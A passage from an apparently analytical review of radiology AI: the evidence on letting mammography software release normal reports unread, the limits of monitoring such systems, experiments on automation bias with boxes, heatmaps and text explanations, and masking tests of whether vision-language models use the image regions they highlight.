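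| Software's tag | Women | Recalled for further tests | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 56,744 | 664 | 10 |
| Not normal | 43,256 | 3,522 | 614 |
| Total | 100,000 | 4,186 | 624 |

If the software had released the first group without a radiologist reading it, it would have reported about 10 of the 624 cancers (1.6%) as normal, or about one for every 5,800 examinations released. But about 650 women without cancer would have avoided a recall.

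The true loss could be a little higher. Radiologists found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 examinations tagged normal when neither used the AI viewer, compared with 1.3 when at least one did. The tag may have made some readers less careful, in which case the better estimate of the loss is about 13 cancers per 100,000 women. But these rates are based on just 25 and 20 cancers, so chance or differences between the groups could also explain the gap.

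Double reading already misses far more cancers than unread release would add. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of 69.9% to 71.7% for the German programme between 2011 and 2016. If the 624 cancers in the table are about 70% of the total, screening misses a further 250 to 270. For the Swedish MASAI trial, ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports a lower figure of 1.76 interval cancers (cancers diagnosed between screening rounds) per 1,000 women after ordinary double reading, or 176 per 100,000. By these figures, unread release would add roughly 4% to 6% to the cancers that screening already misses. Some of the cancers that screening misses are not visible on the mammogram even in hindsight, so not all are reading errors.

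This comparison is limited because the 10 cancers are ones that radiologists would have found. A better argument for releasing examinations unread is the amount of work needed to find those cancers. With two radiologists per examination, finding each one takes about 11,600 readings. PRAIM's radiologists averaged 39 seconds on an examination tagged normal, which works out to about 126 hours of reading per cancer, before any consensus meetings or further tests. A programme short of radiologists might well do more good by using those hours elsewhere. However, the overall time saving would be smaller than it appears from the table. Radiologists averaged 67 seconds on the other examinations, so releasing 57% of the total would save only about 43% of the reading time.

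Vara's software also has a "safety net" for the most suspicious examinations, about 1.5% of the total. If a radiologist calls one of these normal, the software shows an alert with a marked region, prompting the radiologist to reconsider. In PRAIM, 204 women were diagnosed with cancer after a radiologist accepted such an alert, or about 78 per 100,000 women in the AI group. That is far more than the 10 per 100,000 whose cancers are missed when examinations are released unread.

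However, programmes can use the safety net without releasing any examinations unread. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that AI support raised cancer detection by 17.6% when radiologists read every examination, and would have raised it by 16.7% with unread release. Unread release therefore gives up a small part of the gain in detection to save time and avoid recalls. The recall rate would have been 15.0% lower than without AI, compared with 2.5% lower when radiologists read everything.

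### What the trials tested

PRAIM did not test releasing reports that no radiologist had checked. Eisemann and colleagues calculated the estimate after the study by counting every examination tagged normal as having no recall and no cancer detected. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* also notes that the study measured a different use of the AI from the one Vara now has permission to sell. Stefan Bunk, Vara's co-founder and chief technology officer, co-wrote the PRAIM paper.

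The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the rest of the examinations as they did in the study. About one in 70 of these remaining examinations showed cancer, compared with one in 160 overall. Radiologists might become more alert when cancer is more common, or they might recall more women.

PRAIM was also not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for the examinations tagged normal and switched to other software for the rest, which left a higher share of cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with propensity scores, estimating how likely each examination was to be read with AI given the radiologists involved and the software's tag. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI. The correction widened the gap in detection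 rates considerably, from 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without to 6.7 and 5.7. A placebo analysis, which should have shown no effect, gave a difference of only 0.8%, so the adjustment seems to have worked reasonably well.

The Spanish AITIC trial, which Allegretto describes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, came closer to testing unread release. It included 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Under the AI strategy, examinations that the Transpara system rated low risk counted as normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. This reduced the reading workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, whereas PRAIM's calculation predicted a fall. A programme that adopts unread release therefore can't assume that recalls will fall, particularly if it also gives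 radiologists AI support for the rest.

ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) adds that each examination went through both the AI strategy and standard double reading, so no woman's result depended on the AI alone. ScreenPoint, which makes Transpara, counts 11 cancers missed by the AI strategy and 54 missed by the standard one. These counts need some caution, because they differ by 43 while the detection rates imply about 30 extra cancers. If the 11 are right, the AI strategy missed about 35 cancers per 100,000 women that standard reading found, more than three times as many as in the PRAIM example. Some of the 11 may have been in examinations that radiologists did read under that strategy. The company also notes that Transpara is not cleared or certified for autonomous use.

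MASAI has a stronger design because it randomly assigned over 100,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support (1.55 versus 1.76 per 1,000). But according to ecancer, one radiologist still read each low-risk mammogram in the AI group. The trial therefore supports using AI to reduce two radiologist readings to one, but it doesn't show what happens when no radiologist reads the mammogram.

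### Certification and actual use

Vara (2026) announced on 2 September that its software had received CE certification for autonomous reporting of normal mammograms, which the company calls autonomous triage. CE certification allows a company to sell a medical device in the European Economic Area. Vara's software is in Class IIb, the second highest of four risk classes. The certificate covers only organised screening, not women who come to a clinic with symptoms. At least one radiologist must still read every examination that the software does not class as clearly normal. PRAIM's calculation assumed that two radiologists would read each of these examinations, so the certificate allows less human reading.

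The certificate does not require any screening programme to use the software this way, or override national rules that prevent it. Germany's screening programme, where Vara claims more than half the market, follows a binding national guideline and requires two independent radiologists to read each mammogram. It would have to change that requirement before its sites could release reports on mammograms that no radiologist has read. Vara does not expect programmes to adopt autonomous triage "tomorrow". In the company's view, the certificate gives guideline writers a product to make rules about and makes prospective studies of autonomous reporting possible.

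Chest X-rays have had a certified autonomous product for longer, since the Lithuanian company Oxipit launched ChestLink in 2022. It was the first system with Class IIb certification for analysing chest X-rays autonomously. It works like Vara's software, removing X-rays from the radiologists' list when it classifies them as normal with very high confidence. Oxipit estimates that ChestLink can automate 15% to 40% of a site's daily chest X-ray reporting. Before a site starts using ChestLink, Oxipit runs it on the site's old X-rays and compares the results with the radiologists' reports to see what share it could safely report alone.

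Sectra, a Swedish medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 and is still developing ChestLink (Sectra, 2026). It sells ChestLink in Europe and is seeking approval in other markets. Sectra has not said in its announcements how many hospitals let ChestLink release reports that no radiologist has read. Customers can also buy Oxipit's software for uses other than autonomous reporting. In March 2026, Oxipit announced that the German Medical Institute had chosen its software after a test on more than 700 cases. The institute planned to use it to detect abnormalities, prioritise patients and fill in draft reports, all of which still involve a radiologist.

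### Monitoring the system instead of each report

When radiologists read every examination, they can catch the AI's errors before a report goes out. Letting the AI report alone removes that check, and Vara replaces it with a monitoring system called ATMON. ATMON sets the threshold for each site and tracks changes in mammography equipment, software status, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If these move outside set limits, it returns the site to full human reading. Vara compares ATMON to an aircraft autopilot that hands control back to the pilots, and presents it as the human oversight that EU law will require.

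*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI in the UK's National Health Service, first on 115,973 past mammograms and then in a live trial at 12 sites. The live images differed enough from the earlier ones that the AI's threshold needed recalibrating. If a site had used the old threshold to release reports that nobody had read, its error rate would have been unknown.

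Gefter objected at the RSNA debate that no system could yet detect such changes reliably, continuously and in real time. Vara announced ATMON's role nine months later, in effect as a response to Gefter, but the announcements don't include the limits that trigger a return to human reading or figures for how quickly the system detects a fault.

In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand call for robust continuous monitoring before any autonomous use and a simple way to switch the AI off. They also warn that monitoring methods are not yet mature, and that an AI can go on making errors until enough data accumulate to reveal them. The usual method compares the AI's output with the radiologist's report, which does not exist when the AI reports alone.

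PRAIM's figures suggest that a site could not quickly spot a fault in the software from missed cancers alone. The median site screened about 2,000 women a month, and the software would tag about 1,150 of them as normal. If one in 5,800 of those women had a detectable cancer, the site would release one such cancer unread about every five months. A fault that doubled the rate would raise this to two in five months, and most would be discovered only when the woman developed symptoms or attended her next screening.

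Monitoring therefore has to use signals that are available sooner. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking whether the images and the AI's outputs stay stable over time, and how far the outputs have moved from those recorded when the site began using the AI. In the paper's example, a scanner receives a software update in week 6 and the outputs cross the alert limit in week 7. Staff pause the AI while they correct the fault, and the outputs are back to normal by week 10.

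At the median PRAIM site, which screens about 470 women a week, chance alone would typically move the weekly share tagged normal by about 2 percentage points, so a jump from 57% to 65% would stand out within a week. But a fault that made the software miss one type of tumour would hardly change the share, because so few women have cancer.

Brady and colleagues suggest having radiologists check a random sample of cases, but one site's sample would be far too small to detect errors this rare. If radiologists at the median site read 5% of its released mammograms, about 57 a month, they would expect to find one missed cancer every eight or nine years. Vara reports more than 250,000 screenings a month across Germany, and a 5% sample of all the examinations tagged normal there would reveal about one missed cancer a month. Pooling samples across sites could therefore reveal a general decline in the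 software's performance within a reasonable time, but a fault confined to one site's scanner could still go unnoticed unless it also changed the faster signals.

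## Whether showing the evidence helps readers catch the AI's errors

Releasing a report unread gives up the chance that a radiologist will correct it. Boxes and viewing paths are supposed to make checking the report worth the radiologist's time. Lee and colleagues expect GazeX's display to improve "trust calibration", meaning that clinicians would accept its correct conclusions and reject its wrong ones. This can be measured by the catch rate, which is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewing clinician corrects, and the wrong override rate, which is the share of correct AI outputs for which the clinician ends with a wrong answer. A good display would raise the catch rate without raising the wrong override rate. A display that only made clinicians agree with the AI more often would lower both rates, and this would still look like an improvement in accuracy if the AI was usually right.

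As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the obvious experiment, which would give clinicians the same drafts with and without boxes and count the errors they correct. Huang and colleagues came closest, with the inspection sequences from their model ARIVE. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments in which the AI gives a single answer, such as "normal" or "pneumonia".

### One radiologist and 100 drafts

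A radiologist checked 100 ARIVE drafts for clinically significant false findings and omissions, first without the inspection sequences and then, two weeks later, with them. Both sessions used the same drafts and X-rays. The radiologist flagged 8 drafts in the first session, and the same 8 plus 3 more in the second.

Three drafts is a small difference. If the sequences had no effect, and the radiologist was as likely to flag a draft only in the first session as only in the second, all three changes would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. The radiologist also saw the sequences in the second session for every draft, so the extra errors found could be due to a second look at the X-ray or to the longer time spent on each draft.

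The catch rate is unknown because nobody established how many of the 100 drafts were faulty. It may have been low. When the radiologist graded a different random sample of 100 ARIVE drafts, 50 needed more than minor edits. A draft can need substantial editing without containing a clinically significant error, but 50 is far more than 8 or 11.

The sequences may have given the radiologist little to check the drafts against. Huang and colleagues used a language model to compare 597 claims in the drafts with the sequences, and found only two that the sequences contradicted. If a draft and its sequence nearly always agree, their agreement is little evidence that either is right, and the reader still has to examine the X-ray. Huang and colleagues also warn that a fluent explanation could make a wrong finding more believable than it should be.

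### Boxes and the cancers that the AI called normal

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested boxes using AI results they had made up themselves, so that they could control the errors. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The researchers made 78 of the AI results correct, labelled 8 X-rays without a tumour as abnormal, and labelled 4 X-rays with cancer as normal. One radiologist realised that the AI was not real, which left five for the analysis.

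The table gives the radiologists' error rates on the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, not raw counts.

| Session | Cancers missed (4 X-rays that the AI called normal) | Unneeded CT requests (8 X-rays that the AI called abnormal) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file, no boxes | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no boxes | 26.7% | 80.5% |
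| AI result kept on file, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The boxes offset only a small part of the harm from the wrong AI results, but radiologists did miss fewer cancers in the session with boxes than in the equivalent session without them (p = 0.04).

The simulated AI drew a box only when it called an X-ray abnormal, so the four cancers it missed had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes still helped indirectly, by saving effort on other X-rays. With these numbers of errors, 49 of the 90 X-rays would have had a box, and on each of those the radiologist could go straight to the suspicious spot. That would leave more attention for searching the 41 X-rays that the AI called normal.

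The order of the sessions could also explain this result. The session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the same X-rays three times and seen the same 12 wrong results twice. They may have remembered some images or become more sceptical of the AI. The numbers are also very small. Five radiologists reading four X-rays make 20 readings per session, so the fall from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three readings.

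Even if the boxes did free up attention, the benefit might not carry over to draft reports. Every X-ray in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment had one tumour or none, so the experiment didn't test cases like the invented draft, which has a box on a nodule but doesn't mention a pneumothorax in the same chest. In such a case, the box could give the reader more time to search the rest of the image, or it could lead the reader to stop searching.

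AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A false "normal" may therefore keep readers from noticing a cancer in the first place. This is a problem for any display that marks only what the AI has found, because the cancers it missed are left unmarked.

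### Boxes around something that isn't there

The eight X-rays that the AI wrongly called abnormal are a better test of the developers' argument, because the box marked a place without a tumour and the radiologist only had to look inside it. Radiologists accepted the false alarm and requested an unneeded CT in 86.0% of readings without the box and 80.5% with it. That difference is about two of 40 readings and could easily be chance (p = 0.19).

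The readers had asked for a CT on about half of these X-rays without any AI, so the images probably contained something that looked suspicious. The same is probably true of many false findings in practice. The box on the invented nodule, for example, marks a real shadow, so a reader who looks there may be less likely to reject the nodule than the developers assume.

In the two AI sessions without boxes, Bernstein and colleagues told the radiologists either that the AI results would stay in the patient's file or that they would be deleted. When the radiologists expected deletion, they made fewer unneeded CT requests. The reduction was 5.5 percentage points, the same as with the boxes, this time with a p-value of 0.03. Missed cancers also fell, from 33.0% to 26.7%, but that could be chance. Bernstein and colleagues think that radiologists hesitate to contradict an AI on the record because agreeing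 seems legally safer, a concern that researchers have since explored with mock jurors. If so, a hospital that stores AI drafts beside the signed reports might discourage corrections, whatever evidence the drafts show. The radiologists knew that no real patient or lawsuit depended on their answers, so the effect could be quite different in practice.

A 2025 experiment on brain scans suggests that false AI marks mislead inexperienced readers the most. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI marks. On the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

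Two of the false marks the researchers show were on harmless variations in the arteries that can resemble aneurysms. An expert can recognize these variations and quickly dismiss the mark, but a beginner may mistake the bulge for the aneurysm the AI marked. However, the study had only three readers at each level of experience, and Bernstein's radiologists accepted most of the false alarms despite having up to 14 years of experience.

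### Boxes compared with example images

A 2022 experiment with 220 US physicians more closely resembled checking a draft report. Of the physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters of the group were residents. For each of eight patients, the physicians looked at a chest X-ray and then saw written findings and a diagnosis from a simulated AI, which they could accept, edit or discard. The AI was right about six of the eight patients.

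The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of two kinds of explanation. One group saw boxes around the areas that supposedly supported the AI's diagnosis. The other saw the X-ray next to a typical example of the same diagnosis from another patient. Three radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation, so the boxes were probably better than many that a model would draw.

| | Boxes | Example images |
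|---|---|---|
| Physician correct when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physician correct when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians wrongly overrode 7.2% of the AI's correct diagnoses when shown boxes, about half the 14.7% they overrode when shown example images (top row). There was no sign that boxes helped them catch incorrect diagnoses, since the 2.5-point difference in catch rates (bottom row) could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). When catch rates are this low, even a moderate number of wrong overrides makes physicians' answers worse on average than the AI's.

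Two of the patients had a pneumothorax, the finding that the invented draft leaves out. When the AI correctly reported it and showed a box, 141 of 146 physicians gave the right diagnosis. When the AI instead reported pneumonia in a lower lobe, only 11 of 45 physicians shown boxes did, and a similar share of those shown example images, 15 of 70. All of them had opened the X-ray before seeing the AI's answer. The experiment had no group without AI, so it is unknown how many would have found the pneumothorax alone. But many physicians who could recognise it when the AI pointed it out evidently did not diagnose it when the AI suggested something else.

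The researchers also measured what they call simple trust, or "reliance without verification". They divided how far the physician's diagnosis matched the AI's by the seconds the physician spent on the AI's advice. A physician who fully accepts the advice after 10 seconds scores twice as high as one who does so after 20. Quick disagreement gives a large negative score, and slow decisions of either kind give scores near zero. Boxes raised this score both when the advice was right and when it was wrong.

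The name "reliance without verification" is slightly too strong, because someone who checks the finding in the box properly and agrees within five seconds gets the same high score as someone who never looks. Boxes are meant to make checking fast. But if the physicians with boxes had been checking quickly and well, they should have caught more of the wrong diagnoses than the other group, and they didn't. At least when the advice was wrong, reliance without verification fits the results better than fast checking.

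Physicians seemed unaware of the difference. They rated the AI's advice about equally useful with either kind of explanation, so a developer would not have discovered the difference by asking them whether boxes helped. When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists if the AI reported low confidence in its answer, and helped the other physicians if it reported high confidence.

The experiment can't show whether boxes are better than no explanation. If the example images confused people, boxes could look good by comparison even if they were no more helpful than the advice alone.

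### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) did include readings without explanations. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays, though most were not radiologists. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI suggested a single finding, and the participant decided whether it was definitely present, maybe present or absent. The AI was right 70% of the time. It gave no explanation for 20 of the X-rays, a heatmap for 20, a sentence or two of text for 20, and both a heatmap and text for the other 20. The heatmap coloured the areas that had most influenced the AI's answer, and the text described the evidence, much as a radiologist's report would.

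Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. This is a separate question from whether the AI's answer was right. An explanation can accurately describe a hazy area in both lungs and still attribute it to the wrong disease. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a better and a worse half, which gives four combinations:

| Name | AI's answer | Explanation | Example answer |
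|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Poor | Atelectasis |
| Confusing | Right | Poor | Aspiration |
| Misleading | Wrong | Good | Bleeding into the air sacs |
| Convincing | Right | Good | Pneumonia |

Across all the readings, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, because benefits in some cases cancelled harm in others. Clear differences appeared only when the researchers separated cases by whether the quality of the explanation matched that of the answer. When it matched (revealing and convincing cases), heatmap and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points over no explanation. When it did not (confusing and misleading cases), heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

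When the AI was wrong, text explanations alone were the riskiest format. Accuracy was 7.3 points lower than with text and a heatmap together, and 6.2 points lower than with a heatmap alone. Participants were 10.1% more likely to accept a wrong answer with a good text explanation than one with no explanation. They liked text best and, on average, ranked the heatmap version last. They also thought the heatmap version was 17% less accurate than the text version, although both used the same AI.

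Showing Kayser's participants where to look reduced some of the excessive trust that text created, which is encouraging for evidence-linked reports. A draft report is all text, so a reader without visual evidence may be in much the same position as the participants who saw only text. However, heatmaps are vaguer than boxes, and judging one suggested finding is less demanding than checking a whole draft, as a radiologist must.

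The four combinations also suggest which errors a box is likely to expose. If the AI reports a false nodule, a box over clear lung is a poor explanation and exposes the error, while a box over a nodule-like shadow is closer to a misleading explanation. Better boxes would therefore make a model's correct findings easier to confirm but could make some of its false ones harder to reject, and the reader can't tell in advance which kind of case is on the screen.

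### Whether written reasoning helps instead

A newer experiment seems to contradict the finding that text misleads. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 patients each from a short case description and CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step account of how the case led to the diagnosis.

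Radiologists given step-by-step explanations were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, 7.2 points higher than those given only a diagnosis, and 9.7 points higher than those given the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's mistakes.

Their figures on wrong answers only partly support that conclusion. Radiologists followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step explanations. When wrong diagnoses came with almost no explanation, they followed 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the little explanation given was correct. They therefore rejected wrong advice about as often with a long explanation as with almost none. The list was more harmful. Radiologists followed its top suggestion in 63.3% to 80.0% of the cases where it was wrong, perhaps because five named options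 made it seem that nothing else was possible.

More accurate advice probably accounts for some of the gain. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations. It diagnosed about 80% of the patients correctly that way, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis when it gave a list. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step explanations after adjusting statistically for accuracy. But when they kept only the patients for whom all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. They point out that this restriction also removed the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

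The experiment didn't test visual evidence, because the explanations did not refer to places on the image. But it suggests that the form of an explanation can matter as much as having one, and that readers' accuracy can improve for reasons other than catching the AI's errors.

### Highlights in the wrong place

*Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) found something like the opposite of the excessive trust in AI discussed so far. The 12 participants were reporting radiographers, UK imaging staff with extra training that qualifies them to write diagnoses. Each read 18 sets of X-rays of the arm, hand or shoulder, recorded a diagnosis and marked any abnormality. They were then shown the AI's heatmap, followed by its verdict of normal or abnormal.

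The radiographers' consensus matched the AI's verdict on 26 of the 30 sets used, but the heatmaps did much worse. On images where a radiographer had seen an abnormality, the heatmap covered every place the radiographer had marked in 22.2% of cases and none of them in 45.8%. Trust correlated more strongly with the heatmaps (0.58) than with the verdicts (0.37). A badly placed highlight can therefore reduce trust in a mostly accurate AI, and might lead a reader to delete a true finding from a draft because its box is in the wrong place.

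The radiographers rarely changed a diagnosis, though. In 216 responses, they said twice that the AI would change their minds and 35 times that it might. People who have already written down an answer are evidently hard to persuade, which protects them from wrong advice but also keeps them from benefiting from correct advice. Rainey and colleagues had no established diagnoses for these images, so they couldn't tell how often the radiographers were right to keep their answers.

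*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a later experiment that used the same order of image, heatmap and verdict. When the AI was correct, accuracy rose significantly from the plain image to the final verdict, so the order doesn't rule out a benefit. Draft reports normally reverse this order, because the AI's sentences are already on the page when the radiologist begins to check them.

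### Automation bias with a heatmap available

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration of automation bias in radiology. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Trainees' accuracy fell from about 80% when the suggestion was correct to about 20% when it was wrong.

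*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the results for the more experienced readers. When the AI's suggestions were wrong, moderately experienced readers did little better than the trainees, choosing the right category for 24.8% of the mammograms, down from 81.3%. Very experienced readers chose correctly for 45.5%, down from 82.3%.

These readers also had visual evidence. Pictures of the interface published by Imaging Technology News (2023) show a heatmap that the radiologist could turn on and off. Automation bias occurred even though the heatmap was available. Dratsch and colleagues did not compare readings with and without it, so whether it reduced or worsened the bias is unknown. According to RSNA (2023), they next planned to study how to present AI output so that radiologists keep thinking critically.

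### Why the experiments disagree

The mixed results are typical of research on AI explanations in medicine. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025. Of the 13 that measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance, five found gains, six found no effect and two found harm. The review covers other specialties as well as radiology and counts anything intended to clarify an AI's decision as an explanation, so these totals don't measure the effect of boxes alone. It also excludes studies with fewer than 30 participants, such as those by Bernstein, Rainey and Dratsch.

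How often the AI is right explains some of the disagreement. Among the 220 physicians, boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 2.5 when it was wrong. Because the AI was right three times out of four, the average gain was about 5 points. If it had been right only half the time, the gain would have been 2.5 points, and if it had always been right, 7.5. Accuracy improves in each case without any improvement in catching errors. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar split in the studies they reviewed. In two, explanations made clinicians more willing to accept correct advice, and in three, explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the advice was wrong.

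*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports the most favourable result for visual evidence, but its experiment had hardly any AI errors to catch. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images without heatmaps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. The heatmaps missed or barely highlighted a tumour in only three to five images, so a reader could do very well by following the highlights without question. The radiologists also had no AI help in the first round, so the gain reflects both the heatmaps and the AI's answers.

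Compared with having no AI, a marked region on a false finding can only mislead readers, as it did for inexperienced readers of the brain scans. But it might help a little compared with the same wrong answer shown without a mark, and there is a hint of this in Bernstein's figures. The second comparison matters for evidence-linked reports, since the alternative is a draft without boxes.

Chance could also have strongly affected the results, because these experiments included few wrong AI answers. Bernstein and colleagues had 60 readings with wrong AI results in each session. The experiment with 220 physicians had 191 such readings with boxes and 238 with example images. Researchers would need about 325 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 25% to 35% by the usual statistical standard, and more if the same readers account for many of them. Most of these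 experiments could therefore have missed a valuable improvement, such as a box that let clinicians catch an extra tenth of the AI's errors.

Researchers could collect those errors quickly from draft reports. The best chest X-ray model that Corbière and colleagues tested made about two significant errors per report, so roughly 160 drafts with boxes and 160 without would contain enough errors. This estimate doesn't account for repeated readings by the same people. An independent panel would first have to establish the true findings so that the researchers could count omissions as well as false findings. A single large radiology department could run this study.

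## Whether the displayed evidence is true to the model and reveals missed findings

A box can help a reader catch errors even if it doesn't show how the model reached its finding. Lee and colleagues go further, saying that GazeX's display is meant to let clinicians audit the model's reasoning step by step. Judging that claim requires checking separately whether the box is in the right place, whether the model used that part of the image, and whether that part supports the diagnosis.

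Suppose an AI system had written "left lower lobe pneumonia" about the invented patient and drawn a box around the white area at the base of her left lung. The box marks a real abnormality, but the diagnosis is wrong because the white area is fluid. A radiologist who looks inside the box may catch the error from the smooth, curved upper edge that fluid tends to have. But the radiologist can't tell from the screen whether the model used the white area at all. It might have written "pneumonia" because the request form mentioned a cough, and only then placed a box on the nearest white area.

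### Covering the region to see whether the finding disappears

To test whether a model used a region of an X-ray, researchers can cover that region with a black rectangle and ask the same question again. If the model relied on the region, its answer should change. They also cover an equal area elsewhere for comparison, because X-rays don't normally contain black rectangles and adding one can change the answer by itself.

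Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They used 452 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a chest X-ray showed a certain finding. The finding was always present, and radiologists had marked it with a box. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that changed for the four systems that consistently used the image.

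| System | Marked region covered | Equal area elsewhere covered |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B (general-purpose) | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (general-purpose) | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO (image classifier, no language model) | 6.3% | 2.8% |

Covering the marked region changed more answers than covering another area, so these systems use the marked region to some extent. But at least about two thirds of their correct answers stayed the same when it was covered.

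Radiologists who took the same test also kept most of their correct answers. On 100 of these cases, one radiologist changed 38% of correct answers when the mask covered the marked region, and another changed 13%. The three vision-language models fell between them, at 21% to 28%. A mask often leaves some evidence visible, for example when oedema affects both lungs and the box covers only one. One radiologist also judged that only 50 of the 100 boxes covered the main location of the finding. On those 50 cases, the two radiologists changed 62% and 24% of their answers. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored the region.

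In the same experiment, LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes whatever image it received, which was always the right answer to these questions. A language model that received no images got 91.8% right. A developer could attach a radiologist's box to every one of those answers, and the display would look excellent even though the image had played no part in them.

Lotfinia and colleagues also swapped in X-rays from other patients, using a larger set of questions whose correct answer could be yes or no. When the new X-ray had the opposite label for the finding, the four systems in the table changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers. When it had the same label, they changed 18% to 26%. Their answers therefore depend on the image, but they changed only about half the time when they should have.

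*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) notes that in chest X-ray collections, for example, certain question phrasings are almost always followed by "yes", so a model can answer them without using the image. It proposes testing for this by removing the image or replacing it with a blank one, shuffled pixels or a look-alike. Displaying the model's confidence would not reveal the problem. In Lotfinia and colleagues' test, Qwen3-VL-32B's average confidence was higher for correct answers that did not depend on the marked region (94%) than for those that did (82%).

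Covering a region tests whether the model needs it, while cropping the image to that region tests whether it is enough. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) reports that even a perfect crop did not help models answer medical questions and usually made them worse. This may be partly because a crop, like an image with a region blacked out, is unlike the images models are usually trained on. But radiologists also use the surroundings, for instance when they compare one lung with the other, so an accurate box can still leave out some of the evidence for a finding.

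These experiments used radiologists' boxes and single questions. The direct test for an evidence-linked report would be to cover the model's own box, generate the draft again and see whether the sentence linked to that box disappears. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar test, which uses grounding only to choose a candidate region, then alters that region and measures how the model's response changes.

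### The record of heatmaps

Before models could output coordinates, the usual visual explanation was a heatmap. Many heatmaps show attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. By 2019, language model researchers were debating whether these weights explain a model's output, in papers titled *Attention is not explanation* and *Attention is not not explanation*.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested whether attention heatmaps from medical vision-language models show which parts of an X-ray affect the model's answer. They divided each X-ray into 256 squares, greyed out one square at a time and measured how much the answer changed. They then compared these effects with the heatmap. For three versions of MedGemma, the correlation was between −0.17 and −0.05, so the highlighted squares tended to matter slightly less than the others. On a second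 image collection, the correlation was 0.05 to 0.06. In both collections, the heatmaps gave almost no information about which squares had affected the answer.

The model LLaVA-RAD had a higher correlation (0.14), but only because it barely used the image. It gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time.

No heatmap method had more than 22% of its highlighting inside the areas that radiologists had outlined. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that two older chest X-ray classifiers passed the same tests, and conclude that the vision-language models' heatmaps are at fault, not the tests. However, the contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because one of the classifiers had 20.9% of its highlighting inside the outlines, compared with 21.4% for the best vision-language model.

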